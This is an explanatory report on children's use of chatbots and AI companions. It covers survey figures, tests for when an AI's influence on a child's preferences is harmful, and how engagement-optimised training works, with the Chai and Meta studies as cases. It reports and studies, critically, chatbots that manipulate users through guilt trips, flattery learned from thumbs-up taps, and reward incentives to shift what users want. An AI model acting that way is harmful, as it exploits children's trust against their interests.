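# Effects of conversational AI on children's preferences, consumption and dependence

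## How do children use conversational AI today?

Conversational AI is software that holds an open-ended conversation in text or speech. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example, and most teenagers in the United States and Australia have now tried it or something like it. In the same week, a twelve-year-old might ask a chatbot for help with fractions, ask it what to buy for her best friend's birthday, and tell it about a quarrel at school because it replies at once and she would rather not tell her mother. None of these uses is unusual, and a child can do all of them in one app.

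The company behind a chatbot app may earn more if a child comes back often, subscribes or buys something. So it is fair to ask whether the conversations lead her to like things she otherwise wouldn't, whether they change how she spends money or how her parents spend it on her behalf, and whether she starts to need the chatbot for company or for thinking she could once have done alone. Answering any of these questions takes experiments or long follow-up, but surveys can establish roughly how many minors (people under 18) have such conversations, with what kind of product and about what.

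### How a chatbot adapts to one user

Almost every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts what text is likely to follow the text it is given. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it answers questions usefully rather than merely producing plausible text. Each time a child sends a message, the app gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the new message, and the model produces a reply a small piece at a time.

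In this basic form, nothing about the child carries over to the next conversation. The app's maker can add memory by having the app save notes from earlier chats (that she is twelve, plays football and has a friend called Maya) or search old chats for relevant passages. The app then adds these to the new message before the model processes it. If she asks for ideas for Maya's present, the suggestions can take account of a remark she made about pocket money three days earlier. Personalisation is the broader term for adapting tone, topics or suggestions to a user's settings, profile or past behaviour.

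Some teenagers like the idea of AI that adapts to them. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, asked teenagers why they expected AI to be good or bad for society, and one boy answered, "As it gets to know me, it can fit me better." He is roughly right about how personalization works, but the stored details it relies on could also be used to sell him things. Children share many such details. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10- to 17-year-olds for Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Among those who had used a chatbot, 28% had told one what they would like to buy or own, and 12% had told one things they had told nobody else.

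### Assistants, companion chatbots and toys

Assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are chatbots that their makers offer mainly for tasks and information. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are offered mainly for company, friendship or role play. Both use much the same technology, but the maker of a companion adds a persona with a name, a history and a manner of speaking, and instructs the model to stay in character. On Character.AI, users can talk to fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures, or create their own.

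AI toys are stuffed animals or figures, typically with a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a model running elsewhere. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, describe two children, aged 5 and 6, with one such toy. They named it Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear, put it to bed among the other stuffed animals and came back to it through the day. Days later, one of them mentioned something she had learned from it. When the battery ran out, the toy gave a spoken instruction to find a charger, but not to fetch an adult, and the 5-year-old began searching the house. Shah and Murphy-Reuter note that this is only one family, but the example illustrates their main distinction between AI toys and the dolls and television characters children have long been fond of. Those could not respond to what a particular child had just said, refer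 back to last week, or praise the child's answer.

The distinction between AI assistants and companions is blurring. Assistants now have memory and human-sounding conversation, and half of the Australian children who had used one had done so for something personal or social, a category that ranges from health advice to flirting. Children still use the two somewhat differently. Herbert and colleagues found that 46% of assistant users had sought personal advice from an assistant, while 28% of companion users had sought it from a companion. Companion users were more likely to have used one for social purposes such as chatting about interests or role play (43%, against 28% of assistant users). Similar shares had talked about feelings or challenges (20% of assistant users and 23% of companion users). The companion percentages come from only 77 children, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

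Children also tend to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT only after they have used it for other things. Of the children who had done so, 9% did it the first time they used ChatGPT, 34% after using it a few times and 35% after using it lots of times. The researchers suggest that practical use gradually becomes more personal as children grow familiar with the tool. This is a reasonable guess, but the survey relied on children's memories at a single point in time, and a child who uses an app for months has more occasions to confide in it, whatever her reason for starting.

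### How many children use it, and for what

The American nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) published two surveys of 9- to 17-year-olds in 2026. The earlier one, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, covered all kinds of AI, at school and at home. In October, Common Sense Media (2026) published a broader census of screen media, which covered AI only as a free-time activity, alongside television, games and social media. That month the JED Foundation, a mental health group, released results from 5,500 American students, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

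| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Using AI chatbots | 64% |
| Herbert and colleagues | 1,950 Australians aged 10–17, February–March 2026 | Ever using an assistant | 78% (ages 10–12: 64%) |
| Common Sense Media, AI census | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever using an AI chatbot | 67% (ages 9–12: 58%) |
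| Common Sense Media, media census | 1,211 US children aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Ever using AI in free time | 65% (ages 9–12: nearly half) |
| JED Foundation, via NPR | 5,500 US students aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Ever using an AI chatbot | 90% |

Roughly two thirds of American 9- to 17-year-olds appear to use conversational AI, though the JED figure is an outlier. The two Common Sense totals are similar but measure different things, and schoolwork probably explains some of the gap among the youngest. The higher figure of 86% from the March census includes AI-written summaries above search results, which children can see without using a chatbot.

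All the samples have limitations. The Australian sample matches the population on age, sex and region, but perhaps not on enthusiasm for technology, because the children came from volunteer online panels. Recruiting children through their parents is also standard. McClain and colleagues and the Australian study both did this, and *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), by the polling firm SSRS, reports that its March census did too. Children recruited this way may well not disclose things they want to hide from their parents, such as having a virtual boyfriend.

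Fewer children use conversational AI regularly than have tried it. In Australia, 16% of all the children surveyed used an assistant or companion at least daily. About three in ten American teenagers did so in the Pew survey. In the October census, children who had used AI the previous day had spent about an hour with it, and this was true of both 9- to 12-year-olds and teenagers.

Most of this use is mundane. Among American teenagers, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. NPR spoke to a 17-year-old who has a chatbot put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed, and to a 15-year-old boy who uses one to generate practice test questions. The boy also turned to ChatGPT for reassurance, repeatedly asking whether his grades would be all right when he was afraid of failing a chemistry test.

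Children also already use chatbots when choosing what to watch, do and buy. Of the Australian children who had used one, 48% had asked for suggestions or recommendations and 27% had used it for tasks like online shopping or planning a trip. These figures show that chatbots have an opportunity to influence children's choices, but not whether they do.

Children do not seem to enjoy using conversational AI very much. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), Supreet Mann, research director at Common Sense, says AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the October census. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger ones said they enjoyed it "a lot". When asked for the one platform they could not live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT, while 66% of the 9- to 12-year-olds chose YouTube. Mann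 suggests that children may regard AI as a tool, much like a word processor, or may feel ambivalent about using it. The first explanation fits the homework figures better, but a survey average can hide a small group who feel differently.

There is little evidence on children under nine. In Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, a survey from May 2025, 8% of American parents with a child aged 5 to 12 said the child used a chatbot, rising to 15% for ages 11 and 12. In the October 2026 census, 55% of 11-year-olds had used AI. Part of that difference must come from seventeen months of growth, and part probably comes from parents not knowing that their children use AI. In Australia, 85% of parents whose child had used an AI assistant knew about it, compared with only 43% of parents whose child had used an AI companion. Surveys that start at age nine or ten also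 can't show how many 5-year-olds use AI toys.

### Why estimates of companion use run from 8% to over 70%

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (July 2025) reported that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. In August 2026, Herbert and colleagues reported 8% for Australian children, and 10% for teenagers alone. The gap is too large for country and date to explain, but differences in definition can account for most of it.

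The American survey questioned 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), included ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude when teenagers used them that way. The wording shown to respondents, reproduced in a presentation by the study's co-author Michael Robb, excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. But its examples of companion use included chatting about "anything on your mind", and many ordinary ChatGPT sessions would fit that description. Robb told Education Week (2025) that the result was so high he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with general chatbots, though he thought the true number was still likely to be large. Only about a third of the teenagers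 had used companions for social interaction or relationships.

The Australian researchers instead gave children a list of products, asked which ones they had used, and sorted the products by how their makers market them. A girl who talks to ChatGPT every night as her closest friend would therefore count as an assistant user. The method can also count children as companion users when they don't use the app for personal purposes. Only 45% of the children who had used a companion app reported using it for any of the personal purposes the researchers listed, though the researchers suspect that some children were reluctant to report such uses or that the list left out what they do there.

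A third approach is to ask about the activity rather than the product. In the Pew survey, 16% of American teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In the Australian survey, 17% of users, or about 13% of all children in the sample, selected a similar item, hanging out or chatting together. The Australian share rises to 54% of users, or a little over 40% of all children, when advice about health or a tricky situation is included.

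The surveys disagree much less than the headlines do. Roughly one teenager in ten has used a dedicated companion app. Ben's Bites' *A survey of 1,458 US teens* reports a Pew figure of 9% for Character.AI alone, from fieldwork just before the company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. Perhaps one teenager in seven talks to some chatbot for company, and several in ten take personal questions to one. The 72% figure is best read as an upper limit that includes much idle chat and some confusion. The activity figures are more useful for questions about influence, because what a child and a chatbot say to each other matters more than the label on the app.

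Companion apps attract some groups of children more than others. In the Australian sample, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used one, compared with 7% of children without any disability. So had 27% of sexually diverse teenagers, compared with 8% of their straight peers, although the sample included only 96 sexually diverse teenagers. These differences make any link between chatbot use and poor mental health harder to interpret, because children who seek out companions may already have been struggling.

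### Children below the minimum age

Many of these children are younger than the products' rules allow. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, and Anthropic requires them to be 18. Yet in the October census, 36% of American 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had 73% of 13-year-olds, the youngest age that most of the popular products allow. Mann concludes that age limits do not appear to be working for the general population.

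Fewer children use products meant for adults. Herbert and colleagues checked the terms of use for every product on their list and found an 18+ rule for six of the companion apps and for one of the nine assistants, Claude. One child in twenty had used at least one of these adult products. Only 2% of all children had used an adult companion app, but that was roughly a quarter of the 8% who had used any companion app. The survey could not establish whether these children had got past an age check or had never encountered one.

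## When does influence on a child count as harm?

A girl who loves football usually picked it up from somebody, such as a father who watches it, a friend who plays or a coach who noticed that she was fast. Parents, teachers and friends change what children want all the time, often deliberately, and doing so is part of being a good parent. So a chatbot does not harm a child merely by changing what she wants. To define harm, one has to work out how much of the change the chatbot caused and then decide whether that part was bad. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways of making that decision, all with serious flaws.

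### How much of the change did the chatbot cause?

An induced preference shift is the difference between what a person wants after using a system and what the same person would have wanted at that moment without it. As a formula:

S = W(with) − W(without)

W(with) is how strongly a child wants something after a period of using the chatbot, and W(without) is how strongly she would have wanted it on the same date if she had never used the chatbot.

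Suppose a ten-year-old rates her interest in chess at 2 out of 10 in January and at 7 in June, after months of playing it with a chatbot. If her school opened a chess club in March, and the club alone would have brought her to 5, the induced shift is 2 points rather than the full 5-point rise. The formula also counts influence that a before-and-after comparison misses. Suppose a girl loves a cartoon pony at eight and loves it just as much at eleven. If she would have outgrown it by nine without a chatbot that plays the character every evening, the chatbot has had a large effect even though her preference hasn't changed.

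Nobody can observe the same child with and without the chatbot, so W(without) is always an estimate, usually from a group of similar children. It is also ambiguous, because "without" could mean no chatbot, a plainer one with no memory or persona, or whatever the girl would otherwise have done with her evenings, such as reading or watching toy adverts. Parents deciding whether to allow an app need the comparison with no app, while a company deciding whether to give its chatbot a personality needs the comparison with the plainer version.

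Much of the formal work on such shifts is by Micah Carroll, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors. They began with recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show a user. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that companies estimate the shifts a new recommender would cause before releasing it. A company would first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, to infer their tastes and how those tastes drift. It would then simulate how the same users' tastes would change with the new recommender and compare the result with a baseline it considers safe. The researchers tried two baselines, the user's initial tastes and the tastes she would develop if she saw random items, which stood in for having no recommender.

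They measure distance by scoring the items a user picked according to her current tastes, scoring them again according to her baseline tastes, and subtracting the second total from the first. If a girl watches twenty pony videos that she now rates 9 but would otherwise have rated 3, the distance is 20 × (9 − 3), or 120 points.

The researchers tested this only on simulated users, not on children or adults. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement shifted the users' tastes so that their choices became easier to predict. Its recommendations scored 7.49 for engagement, but −0.08 when judged by the users' original tastes and −1.09 by the tastes they would have developed with random items. When the researchers added both baselines to the training objective, those two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57, while engagement fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight,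 but it is about 30%, which a company might not consider slight. Because they designed the simulation to reward shifting users' tastes, the results show that changing the objective can work, but not that real recommenders behave this way.

A penalty of this kind applies to every departure from the baseline, good or bad. The girl's new interest in chess would count against the chatbot just as her lingering attachment to the pony would. We therefore need a way to tell which shifts are harmful, in addition to measuring their size.

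### Would the child endorse the change?

Under one proposal, a change in what a child wants is harmful if the child would reject it on learning how it came about. Suppose a boy discovers that his favourite character praised a game every night because the game's publisher was paying for it. If he then loses interest in the game, his earlier enthusiasm looks like something done to him. The proposal resembles a standard that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

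Influence can also change the values a person later uses to judge it. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates people who had clear preferences before a nudge, or who only lacked self-control, from people whose later preferences are a product of the nudge. In the last group, approval is weak evidence that the nudge made people better off. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, looks for a different test for experiences that transform a person's values, since people may approve of such an experience only because it changed them. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that people might be happy with either choice, in which case their own judgement doesn't show which is better. These problems apply to children because growing up consists largely of experiences that change a person's values.

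Most methods for training AI to serve people assume a fixed reward function, a rule that scores how much a person values each thing an AI system might do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models a reward function that can change and that the system can influence. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. Exposing him to one scores −100 by his present tastes but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at 100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment therefore loses 100 points once and gains 100 every time after that. Over three or more steps, its best strategy is to convert him. Bob would have been appalled by this before the change but is content with it afterwards.

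Judging influence by a person's earlier preferences instead can lead to what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, a system that served those preferences would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to move away from those beliefs. This would be worse for a child, because a chatbot that spent years serving the preferences she had at eight would hinder her growing up.

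A child may not have an earlier self definite enough to consult. Robert Noggle argues in *Special Agents* that most adults have a fairly stable set of core concerns, the values and attachments that give their lives direction, and that others can predict these some way ahead with reasonable accuracy. Children's concerns are far less stable. Some will last into adulthood, but it is hard to tell which. This is the strongest objection to the endorsement test, and it also affects the formula above, because W(without) may have no definite value for a particular girl.

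The objection is serious but not decisive. Adults have the problem too. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points to the finding in behavioural economics that people lack a stable ranking of their options. Nobody can know whether this girl would have outgrown her pony, but comparing two large groups can show whether girls who talk to the pony outgrow it later on average. It would not identify which girls were affected.

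Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences an AI system should serve, and each has a drawback. Serving the person's preferences at each moment, or her final ones, rewards the system for making her easier to please. Serving her initial preferences risks locking her into them. Serving the preferences she would have developed without the system gives it no reason to improve them, for example by introducing her to chess. A ban on any influence often leaves the system with nothing to do. A system that looks only one step ahead can still learn to offer clickbait. Another rule treats one set of preferences as correct, but someone has to choose that set. The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues devised, allows the system to act only if every self the person might become would be at least as well satisfied as if it had done nothing. This rule is the safest of the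 eight, but in Bob's case it also requires the system to do nothing.

In practice, the most useful approach may be to ask the child more than once. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking users in advance how much time they would want to spend on a platform next month, and asking after a change whether they approve of it. If a teenager planned on half an hour a day, spends three hours and wishes she didn't, that is fairly good evidence of harm. Her approval would be weaker evidence that she was unharmed, because the platform may have influenced that too. Even regret needs careful interpretation, since many thirteen-year-olds are embarrassed by things they liked when they were younger, including things that did them no harm.

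### Did the chatbot manipulate the child?

Another proposal considers whether the shift came about through manipulation, which is influence that works by hiding itself or exploiting a weakness instead of giving the person reasons to weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. None fits every case. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and tricks nobody, but nagging is a familiar form of manipulation. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking work on feelings more than on reasoning, and few people object to them. A definition that covers both hidden influence and influence that exploits a weakness handles most of these examples.

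For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes:

- **Incentive:** changing the person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the behaviour is part of something that looks like reasoning or planning towards a goal, and not a fluke.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
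- **Harm:** she would have been better off, on balance, without the influence.

None of the four criteria for manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) is easy to apply. A system can have an incentive and never act on it because it was trained too briefly or on too little data. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in software. Covertness depends on what the child has to be unaware of, which might be the sales pitch, the training process or the fact that she is talking to a machine. Harm requires a judgement about which changes are good for people, and if it is part of the definition of manipulation, using manipulation as a test of harm is circular.

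Covertness is the most disputed axis. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, offer guilt trips as a counterexample, since people often recognise them and still give in. This seems right, at least for companions. When a character tells a thirteen-year-old that it will be lonely if she logs off, nothing is hidden and she isn't coerced, because she is free to leave, but she may well stay.

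The definition of harm should also not require proof that anyone intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes software that tests different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase use. Such software could start using guilt trips that no employee chose. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one can impute intention from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or effects that somebody should have foreseen, much as the law does with negligence. This approach suits children's products because investigators can find out what a company tested and what it ignored.

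Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it harms the child. A father who pretends a spoonful of peas is an aeroplane is tricking his son, but the boy is better off for eating them. An honest chatbot could be such good company that a teenager stops seeing her friends. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) gives the example of hypnotising someone, without his consent, so that he no longer wants whisky. The method is wrong there, not the result. Manipulation is therefore better evidence that a company has wronged a child than that the child is worse off. Even as evidence of a wrong, it is less useful with young children, because a four-year-old can't weigh many reasons and almost anything that influences her must work in some other way. It becomes more useful as children get older and their own judgement deserves more respect.

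### Does the operator gain at the child's expense?

A third proposal counts a shift as harmful only if it serves the interests of the company that runs the chatbot and leaves the child worse off. The company's gain is not enough by itself. A piano teacher earns more when a pupil falls in love with the piano, but nobody thinks the pupil is worse off.

Whether changing a child's wants increases a chatbot's reward is easier for outsiders to check than most things discussed so far. Carroll and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of cause and effect in a system's training. If a path runs from the chatbot's replies through the child's wants to its reward, training gives the system an incentive to change those wants. A companion chatbot rewarded for the number of evenings a girl returns has such a path, because she returns more often if she comes to want its company, while a homework helper rewarded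 only for correct answers does not.

The child's loss is harder to establish, and this is the weakest part of the test. "At the child's expense" already means that she is worse off, so the test can't be applied without an independent account of what is good for her. The losses may also be very small on any one day. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of people who stay on a platform when they do not want to and so miss the chance to do the laundry. Such trivial losses can become serious over years, and a researcher who measured each session separately would miss the harm.

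A product can harm a child even if its operator does not profit. For example, a lonely boy could stop going out because of a free AI companion that a hobbyist released with no advertising. Even when a company charges a flat subscription, its heaviest users may be the least profitable, because long conversations cost more to compute. An operator's financial interest is a good reason to look closely at a product, but knowing whether the operator has one is not enough to determine whether the product is harmful.

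### Does the change close off later options?

Adults can spoil a child's future choices before the child is old enough to make them. In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg based what he called the child's right to an open future on this idea. He argued that a child holds many adult rights, such as choosing a religion or an occupation, "in trust" until she is old enough to use them. In one of his examples, which Millum quotes, anyone who cut off the legs of a two-month-old baby would violate his right to walk down the street, even though he can't walk yet. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that the adult who guards these rights, like any trustee, must sometimes protect them from the child himself.

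Influence on a child can be judged by whether it leaves her able to choose for herself later. This standard can be applied to chatbots even though children have no settled preferences, because it doesn't require knowing what a girl will want at twenty-five. It also means that a chatbot can harm her even if she agrees to its influence. A fourteen-year-old may sincerely prefer an AI companion's company to learning how to make friends, and still lose something she will need.

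Millum's objections are strong, however. Feinberg sometimes writes as if children should reach adulthood with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible". Taken literally, this would forbid a mother from accepting a good job in another city if the new school had no music lessons. Every hour a child spends on one thing also leaves less time for something else. Most writers therefore settle for a reasonable range of options, but Feinberg's argument doesn't show which range is reasonable. Millum concludes in *No right to an open future* that the sound claims people make by appealing to a right to an open future rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

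One of his points applies directly to chatbots. An adult's right to choose her own religion or career doesn't forbid other people from influencing what she wants. If a child's right only holds those adult rights in trust, it can't forbid shaping her preferences as such either. For example, a girl who has lost all interest in swimming still has the option to swim.

Some losses are hard to reverse, such as a skill never learned, a lapsed friendship, spent savings or years of missed sleep. Hardly anyone disputes that children have a claim to develop the capacity to think and decide for themselves. A chatbot that left a child less able to reason would damage that capacity even if every career formally remained open to the child.

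### Harmful spending and harmful dependence

The same comparison applies to spending. Induced spending is what a child spends, or gets her parents to spend, beyond what the family would have spent without the chatbot. It is harmful when the tests above give good grounds to condemn it, for instance because the chatbot used her trust to sell her something she regrets buying.

A chatbot can change a child's preferences without increasing spending, or the reverse. If it makes a boy want a $30 toy dragon for his birthday instead of a $30 toy robot, his preference has changed but his parents spend the same amount. If they refuse to buy the dragon, they keep their money but may face a week of arguments. A chatbot can also increase spending without changing any preference, by offering a girl something she has always wanted when she finds it hard to say no.

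To judge whether a child is dependent on a chatbot, we also need to compare her life while she uses it, her life after she stops, and the life she would have had if she had never started. She is dependent if stopping would leave her worse off than never having started. Heavy use alone doesn't show that she is dependent. A girl who practises French with a chatbot for two hours a day is a heavy user, but if she stopped tomorrow she would still speak better French than if she had never begun, so the chatbot is useful support.

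To judge whether a chatbot has harmed a child, we have to compare him with how he would be if he had never used it. A short-sighted boy sees badly when he takes off his glasses, but no worse than if he had never owned a pair. A boy who has let a chatbot write his essays for a year now writes worse on his own than he would have without it. This is cognitive reliance, in which a child hands over work he needed to do himself and does worse without the chatbot.

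Asking whether a child is worse off than she would have been without the chatbot is too broad a test of emotional dependence on its own. A girl whose best friend moves abroad may be unhappier for months than if they had never met, but we wouldn't conclude that the friendship was bad for her. A child is emotionally dependent on a chatbot only if, in addition, her need for its company persists when that company no longer pleases or helps her, and the need crowds out other parts of her life. The 15-year-old who kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be all right was getting support if the answers calmed him and he went back to his chemistry. If he needed to ask more often each week and felt less calm each time, he was becoming dependent.

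Dependence on a chatbot is harmful when its drawbacks, including the risk of losing the chatbot, outweigh the good the chatbot does. When Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors, any teenagers who depended on a character there lost it on a date they had not chosen.

### Three cases

In the first case, a chatbot suggests chess to a bored ten-year-old, and she takes it up. In the second, an eight-year-old talks every day to a favourite character, which keeps mentioning its own soft toy until she badly wants one. In the third, a fifteen-year-old who used to swim four evenings a week quits to keep chatting with an AI companion.

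| | Chess | Merchandise | Swimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the child endorse it? | Very probably, now and later | Yes at eight; at fifteen she may not care | Perhaps now; later is uncertain |
| Was there manipulation? | No | Yes, if the character uses her affection to sell | Only if the companion plays on guilt or loneliness |
| Does the operator gain at her expense? | Little gain, no clear cost | Clear gain, usually a small cost | Likely gain, possibly a large cost |
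| Does it close off later options? | It opens some | Hardly | Yes, if she loses skills or friends |

A chatbot that gets a girl interested in chess passes every test, though a strict penalty on induced preference shifts would still count against it. It would no longer pass if it let her win every game, praised every move and never mentioned her school's chess club. Her interest might be just as strong, but it would depend on the app, and she could lose it after playing her first real opponent.

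In the soft toy case, a company can wrong a child without harming her much. Children wanted the merchandise of television characters long before chatbots, so the fair comparison is with the same character without the sales talk, which may change her preferences only modestly. We can learn little about harm from an eight-year-old's delight in the toy or her indifference to it seven years later. The method matters more, because she takes the character for a friend, and a friend who is paid to recommend things is exploiting her trust. If her parents buy the toy instead of another present, she loses almost nothing. But the operator gains a lot across a million children, which is a good reason for a rule against the practice even where no single family could show a loss.

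Giving up swimming is the hardest change to judge because the description leaves out important facts. If she would have stopped that spring anyway to study for exams, the companion caused little of the change. If she would have carried on, she has probably lost fitness and daily contact with her team, and after two years away a competitive swimmer may not catch up. It would help to know whether she still enjoys the conversations, whether she would go back to the pool if the app closed, and why she stopped. If she quit because her teammates were bullying her, and the companion helped her work out that she was allowed to leave, then she has had useful support, though her hours on the app might be exactly the same.

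## What does optimising for engagement do to a chatbot?

The fifteen-year-old who gave up swimming might have a companion that pleads with her to stay whenever she says goodnight. Training that rewards long conversations can produce that plea even if nobody at the company wrote it. Engagement optimisation means training or selecting a system by how much people use it, such as how long they stay, whether they come back, or how often they tap a thumbs-up. Chai and Meta have published detailed accounts of doing this with chatbot characters, and OpenAI has explained how training partly on users' approval went wrong in ChatGPT.

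### From a business measure to a sentence on the screen

A company usually starts with retention, the share of new users who are still using the app after a week or a month. Retention is hard to train on directly because it takes weeks to measure and doesn't show which of the hundreds of replies a child read made her come back. Engineers therefore look for signals that arrive within minutes and belong to a single reply. The app logs whether the child answered the reply, tapped a thumbs-up or a heart, or asked for a different one.

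The engineers use these logs to train a second model, called a reward model. It takes a conversation and a possible next reply and outputs a number, such as the probability that the user will write back. After training on enough logged examples, it can score replies that no user has seen.

The company can use the scores in two ways. The simpler way is to leave the chatbot unchanged, have it draft several replies to each message, and show the user the draft with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's internal numbers to make high-scoring replies more likely. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another, and keeps the new version if its group uses the app more. Conversations with the new version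 become the logs for the next round.

As a formula, reinforcement learning looks for the chatbot with the highest value of

J = average of R(x, y) − β × D

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the chatbot's reply and R is the reward model's score. D measures how far the chatbot has drifted from an earlier version of itself, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is there because a chatbot that drifts too far tends to produce odd replies that score well but that nobody likes.

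Suppose a company cares about an immediate answer and about a visit the next day, and counts the visit double:

R = P(user replies) + 2 × P(user returns tomorrow)

Suppose a boy who has been revising for a chemistry test tells a chatbot at 9:40 p.m. that he finally understands the material, and the chatbot drafts two replies. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Draft reply | P(replies) | P(returns tomorrow) | R |
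|---|---|---|---|
| "You've got it. Get some sleep, and good luck." | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| "Nice! But one kind of question catches nearly everyone. Want to see it?" | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.90 |

The second reply scores higher, although it makes the boy slightly less likely to come back and he probably needs the sleep, which the formula doesn't count. The first reply would score higher only if the company weighted a return visit more than twelve times as heavily as an immediate answer, because the gap in replies (0.60) is twelve times the gap in return visits (0.05). The second reply might be better for the boy if there really is such a question and it comes up in the test, but the formula gives the same score whether or not the question exists.

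### Chai and Meta

The company behind Chai, an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, gave the first full public account of this loop. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a chatbot that is tiny by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The team trained reward models on millions of logged replies. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as a success if the user wrote back at all, but requiring two more messages worked better. The app then drafted four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score.

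The last replies in every conversation count as failures under this scheme, however good they were. If a child stops chatting because a reply answered her question well, that reply gets the same label as one that bored her.

The most informative test ran for thirty days. Each group of new users talked to a version of the chatbot that used one of three reward models, or none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
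|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Long conversations and returning users are different targets. The version that prolonged chats the most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that people rejected did twice as much for retention but barely lengthened chats. The paper is unfinished in places, with the letter X in place of some results, but the figures for this test are complete. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who stay longer are enjoying themselves, without checking this separately, and they do not report users' ages.

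Meta's much more recent account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is roughly how regularly people used the characters during the test week, and depth is how much people used them if they used them at all. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight more versions and tested each for seven days, typically with a tenth of the traffic on the new version and a tenth on the old. Seven of the eight raised engagement, and the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

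Most of the reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Nie and colleagues also tried to use signals from users, such as a thumbs-up or a further message within ten minutes, but found them misleading. People tend to tap the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a reward model trained on those taps learns to favour flattery. The team ended up using such signals only to help choose example replies for the chatbot to imitate. Letting characters send pictures that users had not asked for was associated with higher use.

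The twelfth version shows that this kind of training can overshoot. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had also started scattering emojis through its replies. Engineers afterwards treated any figure above 65% as a warning, which was a sensible way to protect engagement.

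Nie and colleagues judged their models on engagement, safety and how well the characters followed their instructions. Their criteria did not include whether people were glad to have spent the time, and a seven-day test would be a poor way to find out. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that short design cycles prevent designers from seeing how people fare late in a relationship with a companion. A teenager who slowly became dependent on a character would count as a success in a seven-day test. Nie and colleagues give no ages, but Instagram admits users from 13, so the test groups may have included teenagers.

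It is mildly reassuring that Meta's training improved only the next reply to a fixed stretch of conversation, so it did not directly reward a character for a plan lasting weeks. The A/B tests could still favour a version that had the same effect as such a plan, but only if the effect showed within seven days.

### When users like the wrong thing

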